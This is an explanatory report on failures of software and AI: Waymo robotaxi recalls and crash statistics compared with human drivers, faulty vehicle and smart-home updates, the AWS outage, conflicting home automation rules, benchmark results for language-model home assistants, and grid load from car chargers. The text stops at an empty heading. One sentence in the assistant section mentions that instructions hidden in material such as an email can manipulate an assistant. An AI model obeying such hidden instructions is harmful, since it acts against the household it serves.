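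Accounts differ on when the three cars entered the closure. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, citing a DMV spokesperson, but Rivers gives 9 November, citing the recall documents. If both refer to the same event, they disagree on whether it happened before or after Waymo's update on 6 November. The later date is more likely, since Waymo had no reason to report falsely that its cars had failed after an update.

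Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city, although the DMV's order covered only California. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway service had operated in five of the company's 13 areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. The wider pause makes technical sense because cars in Miami run the same software as cars in Burlingame.

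On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already completed the repair for this second recall on 6 November.

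News reports give different sizes for these recalls. Rivers puts each at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins reports more than 4,400 for the recall involving closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. The figure of 4,488 is very likely correct, since 3,871 is the number in the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars, and somebody probably copied it from that older filing.

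### Flooded roads

The flooded-road recall started with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The sensing had worked, so the error was in the decision to continue.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to encounter deep water, but did not make the software able to stop for it. Such restrictions are quick and fairly dependable, but they rely on good forecasts and maps, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. In May, Waymo was still developing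 the final remedy.

### Updates that disabled ordinary cars

Faulty updates also affect ordinary cars, and the code that fails is usually conventional. On the weekend of 11 October 2025, Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some of the cars that installed it lost drive power, in certain cases while moving, and a few owners reported losing it at highway speed. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a corrected one.

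A car that won't start after an update leaves its owner stuck in the driveway. The Jeeps were more dangerous because they started normally and failed later, so owners had no reason to suspect a fault before joining traffic. However, each Jeep had a driver who could steer it to the shoulder.

Tesla's recall of October 2021 involved the opposite error, with cars braking when they should have kept going. A new test version of Full Self-Driving reached 11,704 vehicles. When a car's computer woke from a low-power state, two of its chips could fail to communicate properly. The learned models that interpret the camera images then produced unreliable estimates of other vehicles' speeds, and some cars gave false collision warnings or braked hard for no reason. The fault was in ordinary code, but it took effect through the learned models. Tesla returned cars to the previous version within hours, released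 a repaired one within days and then filed the recall.

In these cases, remote updates spread the fault to thousands of cars over a weekend and repaired it before most owners could have booked a visit to a dealer. Faulty software can be withdrawn quickly only when an earlier version works, as Tesla's did but Waymo's did not in construction zones.

### What recall counts can show

NHTSA counted 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. The share that concerns software depends heavily on whether one counts recalls or the vehicles and equipment they cover. Tesla remotely repaired about 4 million cars under two of that year's recalls, one because the text on some warning lights was too small and the other because the software could fail to detect an unlatched bonnet. These two made up 0.2% of the year's recalls but more than a tenth of the vehicles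 and equipment recalled. Other recalls were also repaired remotely, so the full share repaired this way was higher.

Inconsistent classification also makes software recalls hard to count. NHTSA put Waymo's construction-zone recall in a category ending in "software" but put its flooded-road recall in one without that word, although both concern the same driving system. A search by category could therefore find one and miss the other. Manufacturers also use software to work around faulty hardware, for example by limiting how far a defective battery can charge, while some software faults require a dealer visit because the affected computer cannot receive remote updates. Software recalls and remote repairs therefore overlap only partly, and any exact percentage for either depends on how such cases are classified.

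The number of recalls is also a poor measure of danger, and so is the number of vehicles recalled. Tesla's recall for undersized warning text covered about 700 times as many vehicles as Waymo's school-bus recall, but few people would consider it the greater risk to children. The number of events behind each recall also varies widely. The flooded-road recall followed one event, while the June recall followed 13. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, groups those 13 into a single record.

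A company that looks harder for faults will report more of them. Waymo owns its cars and can examine their data, and it found the first school-bus event without being prompted by a citation or complaint. Makers of ordinary cars depend more on customers and dealers to notice problems. Waymo has filed four recalls in 2026, while Baidu had published no cause for the Wuhan outage by early September. That difference mostly reflects how much each company discloses and doesn't show which is safer.

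Recalls also do not cover every serious failure. None of Waymo's eight recalls concerns the San Francisco blackout, after which the company changed its software and operations without reporting a safety defect.

The dates and causes in the filings are more informative than the totals. They show that Waymo can update thousands of cars within two weeks, and that two of its most serious faults continued in some form after the repair. Judging whether the remaining risk is large would require the number of failures per mile, or per encounter with a school bus or a closed lane, but US recall reports do not have to include either.

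## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers despite these failures?

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The size of the difference depends on how researchers match the two groups. The evidence is much thinner for deaths, freeways and other operators. Recall reports don't help with this comparison because they give no failure rate per mile.

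### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures imply that Waymo's cars had 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, and about 182 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,023 expected. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside the car.

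The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. It compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, instead measured claims against the driver's liability insurance.

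| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Death or serious injury | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
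| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property damage claim | 88% | Statistically significant |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claim | 92% | Statistically significant |

The intervals show how far chance alone could move each result. The intervals in the Waymo rows are based on the crash counts and assume the human rate is exact. They do not account for a poorly matched benchmark, which is the more serious uncertainty.

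Waymo's method comes from two peer-reviewed studies by its own researchers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the earlier study covered 7.1 million miles and found that the rate of injury crashes was 80% lower and the rate of police-reported crashes 55% lower. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 groups of crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest figures show 15 injury crashes of this type, compared with 404 expected.

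Rear-end crashes fell much less, with 88 against 169 expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance. This helps to explain the smaller fall, because software can keep a car's distance from the vehicle ahead but has little control over the driver behind.

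### How researchers match cars and people

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. Its researchers leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes do not reach the police, so every 68 reported crashes count as about 100. Without this adjustment, the human rate drops from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage in injury crashes shrinks from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks, so they probably understate the human rates slightly.

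Choosing the wrong unit can distort the result even more. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the operator's crash rate, relative to that of human drivers, look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

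Teoh and colleagues accounted for under-reporting by removing robotaxi incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, rather than by adding missing human crashes. Federal rules at the time required operators to report almost any contact, so the reports included cars scraping their undercarriages on the way into parking lots. Two of the three researchers had to agree on whether to remove each incident; otherwise, all three discussed it.

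The answer depends largely on which crashes the researchers count. Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes in driverless operation, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate of 4.06. Only 25 of these clearly deserved a police report, and counting those alone would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. The researchers also included 39 doubtful cases, which gave the published figure of 68% below.

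The same problem affects comparisons with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human-driven cars from Uber and other ride-hailing services. Its rates range from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, depending on the service and type of operation, well above any rate based on police reports. Waymo replies that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

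San Francisco also shows how much location matters. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Under-reporting explains only a small part of this fivefold gap. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. They found that Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% below the human rate in the San Francisco area, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Waymo's weighting makes sense in principle because its cars work in the densest districts, but the exact size of its advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

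### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo answers that the comparison measures how its cars affect safety on roads as they are. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for them in the same way.

The benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety equipment. The insurance study accounts for this better, because Swiss Re separately compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

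A stronger objection is that some Waymo cars drive empty, so they have fewer people to injure in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the improvement.

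Empty miles also add traffic. If half of a robotaxi's miles carry no passenger, it drives two miles for each mile with a passenger. Doubling Waymo's injury-crash rate accordingly gives 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. This comparison is the harshest on Waymo because it assumes a private car that makes no extra trips, whereas human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

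Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cars have also driven little in snow. The most important gap is that all of these crash-rate comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The favourable results therefore do not resolve California's concerns about Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes.

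### Other operators

Waymo's results do not apply to other companies, which use different software and safety procedures. US operators must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a comparable crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all reporting operators, a method that does not require mileage but cannot show how often any of them crash.

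Even when mileage is available, a crash rate based on few miles is very uncertain. Waymo had two qualifying crashes in its first 555,000 driverless miles in Austin, or 3.6 per million miles, almost the same as the human rate of 3.48. With only two crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

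Tesla's robotaxi record should be read with the same caution. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter analysis critical of the company, finds that robotaxi crashes in the latest NHTSA reports grew faster than the miles driven. The trend is concerning, but it does not show that the cars crash more than people do. Showing that would require a comparison with human drivers that uses the same definition of a crash. Tesla's fleet is also still small, at about 1,000 robotaxis.

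Tesla's much larger body of data on driver assistance cannot fill the gap in evidence on driverless cars, because a person supervises the cars it covers. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment from January to September 2026, including 414 off highways, an increase of 186% in a year. Tesla says cars using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. City miles rose from 36% to 42% of the total between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. City driving is harder, so this shift could raise the average crash rate even if the software had not become worse.

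Baidu's service in China falls outside the US reporting rules, so none of these studies tests its safety. Even if Baidu reported few crashes or injuries, outsiders would need the mileage, the definition of a crash and a benchmark for the same Chinese streets to judge whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Baidu has not explained what caused the Wuhan outage, which gives outsiders little reason to accept its safety claims without evidence.

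### Why deaths take longer to measure

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, there are about 70 injury crashes for every fatal crash. A fleet can therefore drive for years without a death and still provide only weak evidence about its fatal crash rate.

Suppose a fleet has an average of *r* deaths per mile and drives *n* miles. If deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

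- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = 3.0
- r = 3/n

To show that its rate is below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which gives a range of 214 to 273 million miles. Each fatal crash raises the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
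|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

Waymo has passed the first of these distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June and, at more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), had probably passed 350 million by early December. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Any fatal crashes up to June should be among the 3 that killed or seriously injured someone, unless Waymo was still waiting for the police report.

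The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, since it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over their 222 billion comparable miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 6 such involvements in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference if none of Waymo's 3 serious crashes was fatal. It would be a reasonable explanation if all 3 were, because a fleet with the human rate would have 3 or fewer involvements about 15% of the time.

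Simulation provides earlier but weaker evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many deaths of the kinds human drivers cause now, but the simulations cannot reveal new kinds of fatal error that it might introduce.

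At 4 million miles a week, Waymo takes more than a year to drive 250 million miles. It replaces its software many times in that period, so no single release will accumulate enough miles to prove its own death rate. Waymo's long-term trend is still encouraging. The company earlier cited 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and the current total implies about 46 in the following 200 million. The rate roughly halved, although changes in the mix of cities or in the method may account for some of this.

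### What crash rates leave out

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, to match the way police databases count vehicles. This includes a crash in which another car hits a stationary robotaxi, but not one in which a driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits a cyclist. Crash rates also exclude harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. The stoppages in San Francisco and the illegal passing of school buses would barely affect these figures, because few or none of those events involved a collision.

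A low average crash rate can also hide the risk of a rare failure across the whole fleet. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one crash with death or serious injury every eight days, or about 46 a year. Suppose that once every ten years a faulty update caused 100 such crashes in one city in one evening. That would average 10 a year, so the fleet would still prevent about 36 a year overall. The cars would be safer than human drivers on average, even though that evening's crashes would overwhelm the city's hospitals. The shared failure would have to cause about 460 serious crashes each decade to cancel the benefit.

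Nobody knows how often such a failure would happen or how large it would be, and hundreds of millions of miles of driving provide little evidence about either. Because the cars share software, 4,000 of them driving on the same evening are closer to one test than to 4,000, so years of operation and the number of updates matter more than miles. Waymo has run a public driverless service since 2020 without a mass collision, but by the same 3/n rule, six years without one cannot rule out an average of one every two years.

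## What goes wrong in smart homes, and can it reach the power grid?

Household devices can fail in large numbers at once, as robotaxis do. Most of these failures are a nuisance, such as a lamp that doesn't respond. Some are more serious, because software also controls heating, locks and fridges. Homes now also contain car chargers and heat pumps, which use enough electricity to disturb the power grid if very many switch on together.

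Failures in smart homes fall into four types, which differ in the software at fault and in how far one error spreads:

| Failure | Software at fault | Homes affected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cloud service | Usually ordinary code on a distant server | All that depend on the service |
| Faulty update | Usually ordinary code in the device | All that install it, or only those that meet some rare condition |
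| Conflicting automation rules | Rules that the household set up | Usually one |
| Misread instruction | A learned model | Usually one, unless a new version of the model changes its behaviour everywhere |

### When the cloud service disappears

On 20 October 2025, people in several parts of the world were unable to control their smart beds because of a fault in a Virginia data centre region run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the outage to the automatic maintenance of an address list.

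Programs find one another on the internet through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns a name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use, has so many machines that software has to keep its entries in the directory up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that one can fail without stopping the rest. That night they interfered with each other:

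1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
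4. The faster Enactor then ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come into force, and every address in the entry disappeared.
5. The empty entry left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so staff had to repair it by hand.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. The error was in ordinary code and had gone unnoticed because that order was so unlikely.

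The addresses vanished at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, which was 2:48 a.m. in New York. Amazon's engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the directory in 2 hours 37 minutes. The whole outage lasted about 14 and a half hours because the fault had already set off other failures. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a short-term lease on each one, and it needs DynamoDB to keep the leases current. Many had expired by the time the database came back. The system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases had been renewed by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then delayed newly rented computers until mid-morning. Computers that customers had already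 started kept running throughout.

A silent error can defeat a precaution, as happened with Amazon's customer support site. The site switched to another region, as its designers intended. They had also set it to bypass a certain account check if the check returned no response. But the check returned invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

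Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover called the Pod that heats and cools the sleeper, and a base that tilts the bed, both controlled through an app. Before the AWS outage, the app couldn't change the temperature or angle without an internet connection, according to The Verge, whose reviewer woke up with a bed stuck upright. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* describes other owners who were left with the heat at full power, and one who unplugged the bed.

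The beds probably kept the last setting they had received. A press account in the AI Incident Database says they were "heating up uncontrollably", but the owner it quotes complained of sweating at a setting of +5 that could not be turned down. A temperature that is comfortable at bedtime can be too hot later in the night. Amazon's report does not list a learned model among the causes.

The beds lacked a good equivalent of a driverless car's minimal risk condition. A thermostat can reasonably keep its last setting in winter, but a heated bed should gradually return to a neutral temperature if it loses its connection for about an hour. Two days after the outage, the company began releasing a software update that lets the app control the bed directly over Bluetooth as a fallback. The update worked on beds people already owned, so the lack of offline control had been a design choice rather than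 a hardware limit.

Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a fallback called Backup Mode, which lets owners switch the bed on or off, change its temperature, lay it flat and silence an alarm. The bed stops adjusting its temperature automatically during the night, because that relies on heavy computing in the cloud. The bedtime schedule does not start either, although a mechanical timer can start something at a set hour. The company planned for Backup Mode to start by itself after five minutes without Wi-Fi. In a cloud outage, however, Eight Sleep's staff have to turn it on, so owners still depend on someone at the company noticing the problem in the middle of the night.

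Bluetooth also cannot help if the equipment itself has stopped working. On 1 December 2026, Dent (2026), in *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs following a 'mass bricking'*, reported that the company was replacing some older units that had ceased to function. (A "bricked" device is one that has become as useful as a brick.)

Other products avoid the problem by keeping control inside the house. Most smart home devices need Wi-Fi, but some communicate through their own hub and keep working without the internet (Fingas, 2026, *How to keep your smart home running even if the internet goes*). Buyers can rarely tell from the box which kind of lamp or lock they are getting.

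### When an update breaks the device

A device that works without the cloud can still receive a bad update. In January 2016, Nest thermostats in many American homes drained their batteries and shut down during a cold spell. In *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a New York Times article carried by NDTV, the writer describes waking at 4 a.m. to a crying baby. The thermostat was off, and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C) instead of the 70°F (21°C) the writer had set.

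Nest's vice president for engineering blamed a December update whose bug "didn't show up for about two weeks". A week-long trial on a few thermostats would have missed the bug. The delay also meant the fault appeared in midwinter, after the update had spread. Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of its customers. For some of them, the repair took nine steps, including taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it with a USB cable for 15 minutes, putting it back and charging it again for at least an hour.

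LockState made a simpler mistake on 7 August 2017, when it sent its 6000i door locks an update meant for another model, the 7000i. Threatpost (2017) reported that the update disabled the locks of more than 500 customers, about 200 of whom used them for Airbnb rentals. The locks could no longer connect to LockState's servers, so the company could not fix them remotely and had to offer repairs or replacements. Many owners could still use the physical key that came with the lock. Checking that the update matched the model, either on the server or in the lock, would have prevented the failure.

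A similar release mistake affected Samsung fridges in South Korea in September 2026. The fridges stopped cooling after their owners accepted an update through Samsung's SmartThings app. Some owners unplugged the fridge or reset the circuit breaker, but neither worked, according to NewsTomato's *삼성냉장고 업데이트 후 작동 중단* (2026). Many people had filled their fridges for Chuseok, the autumn harvest holiday, and one owner quoted in TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix* had to throw away 20 kg of food.

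Samsung said the update reached customers by accident during a test. TechSpot reports that it was released too early and NewsTomato that it was the wrong update for those customers, but both may be describing the same mistake. Samsung stopped distributing the update and promised an emergency fix. It is unclear how many fridges failed. The affected fridges can recognise groceries using Google's Gemini, a learned model, but Samsung's explanation suggests that the fault lay in its release procedure rather than the AI.

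Another faulty update did far less damage because its trigger was rare. In June 2026, an update disabled some Philips Hue Bridge Pro units, the hubs that control the company's smart lights. According to the manufacturer's statement, quoted in Hueblog's *Philips Hue Addresses Faulty Firmware Update*, a hub failed only if its owner had turned off automatic updates, stayed on an old version for a long time, and then installed the update by hand after it had been stored on the hub for more than ten days. Fewer than 100 hubs failed worldwide.

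Some of those owners may have turned off automatic updates to avoid a bad one. Engadget's *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs* reports that Philips replaced the hubs free of charge, even if they were out of warranty. But the hubs had no backup function, so each owner had to set up the whole system again, which could include up to 150 lights and 50 accessories.

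### When two sensible rules collide

The equipment can also work perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because the household's own instructions conflict. Suppose a couple set up two rules for their front door:

- At 11 p.m., lock the door.
- When one of our phones arrives home, unlock the door.

Both are reasonable, and for months they cause no trouble. Then one night the following happens:

1. At 11:00 p.m. the door locks. Both people are in bed, with their phones beside them.
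2. At 2:10 a.m. one phone loses its satellite signal and estimates its position from a distant mobile mast, 400 metres away. The system records that its owner has left.
3. At 2:14 a.m. the phone finds its true position again. The system records an arrival and unlocks the door.
4. The door stays unlocked until 11 p.m. the next day.

The couple wanted a lasting state, a door that stays locked all night, but their rule is triggered by an event, the clock reaching 11. After that, nothing in the system keeps the door locked. This is a silent error, because every command succeeded and no program raises an exception. The couple could limit the unlocking rule to the daytime, but then whoever comes home late will need a key.

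The chance of a conflict grows faster than the number of rules, because any two of them might interfere. A home with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the totals are as follows:

| Rules | Pairs | Chance of at least one conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% |

The 1% is an assumption, and many pairs in a real home involve unrelated devices. Researchers have analysed published rules and apps to find out how common such faults are. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) checked 65 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform against 35 safety and security properties, which describe what a home's devices should and should not do. Nine apps (14%) broke at least one property on their own. Combinations of apps produced 11 further violations that no app caused alone.

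Wang, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, studied IFTTT, a service on which people share rules of the form "if this happens, do that". They used the installation counts of 315,393 shared rules to construct sets of rules that a household might plausibly have. In 66% of these sets, rules could interact in a way that created a security weakness. That share is much higher than the one in *Soteria*, but *Soteria* counted single apps that break a property, while this study counted whole sets of rules with at least one risky interaction. The sets were also artificial, and a possible interaction may never occur in practice.

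Neither study counted faults in occupied homes, so they don't show how many doors actually unlock at night. There is better evidence that people find such faults hard to spot. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which contained one of ten types of bug. For most types, participants predicted the rules' behavior less accurately when a bug was present. People who set up their own rules might do better because they know their homes, but they might also miss bugs that come from their own assumptions.

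### When the assistant misunderstands

An older voice assistant compares a request with a set of known phrases. If nothing matches, it gives an error message and does nothing, which is annoying but alerts the speaker to the failure. An assistant based on a language model uses the request and a description of the home's devices to write a command for one or more of them. If it misinterprets the request, it may write a valid command for the wrong device, and the lamp or boiler will carry it out without reporting an error.

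Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models in *HomeBench*, including on invalid requests, which a good assistant should recognise, such as one for a device that the home does not have. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of 0.0% on invalid requests that involved several devices. Such requests are less common than ordinary ones, so this is not the model's general success rate, but they do arise, for instance when someone replaces a lamp and keeps asking for functions that only the old one had.

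*SimuHome* (Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 600 tasks in a simulated home where devices affect their surroundings. An air conditioner, for example, gradually cools the room. The models generally managed simple requests but had trouble inferring what a speaker wanted from an indirect remark, checking the current state of the home and, above all, scheduling actions for later. GPT-4.1, the best of the 11 models in the original test, completed 54% of the tasks.

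Both tests used models that are now well behind the best available, and their tasks were deliberately hard, so today's assistants probably do better in daily use. The pattern of errors matters more than the percentages. The models did worst on scheduled requests, where a person is also least likely to catch a mistake. Someone who asks for the kitchen light and gets the hall light notices at once and asks again, but someone who asks for the heater to go off in two hours and then goes to bed won't check whether it did.

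Even a low error rate adds up across many homes. Suppose ten million households each make ten requests a day, and the assistant gets 99% of them right. Each household sees a mistake about every ten days, but the total is a million wrong actions a day. These mistakes are mostly independent and harmless. A model update could cause the same mistake in many homes, for example by applying "turn it down" to the heating instead of the music. People can also manipulate an assistant by hiding instructions in material it processes, such as an email.

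### How often homes are affected

No public source gives a failure rate for smart homes. Household devices have no reporting system as detailed as the one for vehicle recalls. American manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, but that requirement may well not cover a fridge that spoils food or a bed stuck upright.

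Most of the available figures come from the companies and are hard to use. Nest said it had fixed 99.5% of cases or customers but didn't say how many thermostats had failed. The remaining 0.5% would be 5,000 cold homes if a million had failed, but 100 if 20,000 had. Samsung's total is unknown. Amazon's report describes the outage minute by minute but does not count the beds, locks or lamps that stopped responding. Amazon may have no way of knowing, since it sees only its customers' servers.

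Press coverage fills some of the gap, but reporters favour striking stories, so a $2,000 bed that overheats its owner is more likely to be covered than a thousand lamps that fail to turn on. Legal terms can also hide failures. In 2016, Nest's terms of service sent disputes to private arbitration, and Sonia Gill, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, told the New York Times that customers had to keep the terms confidential and so could not warn others. The cases above therefore show what can go wrong, but not whether a connected thermostat fails more often than the mechanical one it replaced.

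### Why timing matters to the grid

A grid stores very little electricity in its wires, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as people use from one second to the next. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. Operators keep reserves to correct this. Some respond within a second, while others need several minutes to start.

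Grid operators rely on diversity of demand, meaning that people do not all use electricity at the same time. A million households may own kettles, but only a few thousand kettles are boiling at any moment. Britain's best-known exception came at the end of the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany, when viewers got up together and demand jumped by about 2.8 GW. The operator could prepare because it had the television schedule, but it would have no similar warning of a software fault.

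Car chargers could produce a larger jump. A typical British home charger draws 7 kW, so a million of them starting together would add 7 GW, about 15% of the country's winter peak demand. This could happen without an error, because many electricity tariffs become cheaper at a fixed time of night and owners set their chargers to start then. Chargers that were in use before a power cut may also all restart when the supply returns.

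Britain's answer is the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, which have applied since June 2022 to new private chargers for homes and workplaces. Each charger must wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts or changes its rate of charging. It must also be possible to raise the maximum remotely to 30 minutes, and the owner can override the delay. For a million chargers with delays spread evenly, the effect is as follows:

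| Maximum delay | Rise in demand | Extra demand after 1 minute | Extra demand after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All at once | 7 GW | 7 GW |
| 10 minutes | 0.7 GW a minute | 0.7 GW | 7 GW |
| 30 minutes | 0.23 GW a minute | 0.23 GW | 2.3 GW |

The delay hardly affects the driver, since the car is usually plugged in all night. It gives the slower reserves time to start and staff time to notice something unusual. It works only if the delays differ between chargers. If a programming error made every charger of one brand produce the same "random" number, they would all wait, say, seven minutes and then start together.

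Randomisation does not reduce the total load, because all million chargers are still running after ten minutes. This is a problem for the local network, which can overload long before the national grid does. Suppose a neighbourhood transformer can supply 500 kW and its 200 homes normally use 400 kW on a winter evening. If 30 cars charge at once, they add 210 kW and overload it by more than a fifth, whether they start in the same second or over ten minutes. The regulations partly address this by requiring chargers to be preset to charge outside peak hours, though owners can change the setting. But if everyone charges during the same cheap hours, the local peak shifts to those hours.

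### Thermostats that wake up together

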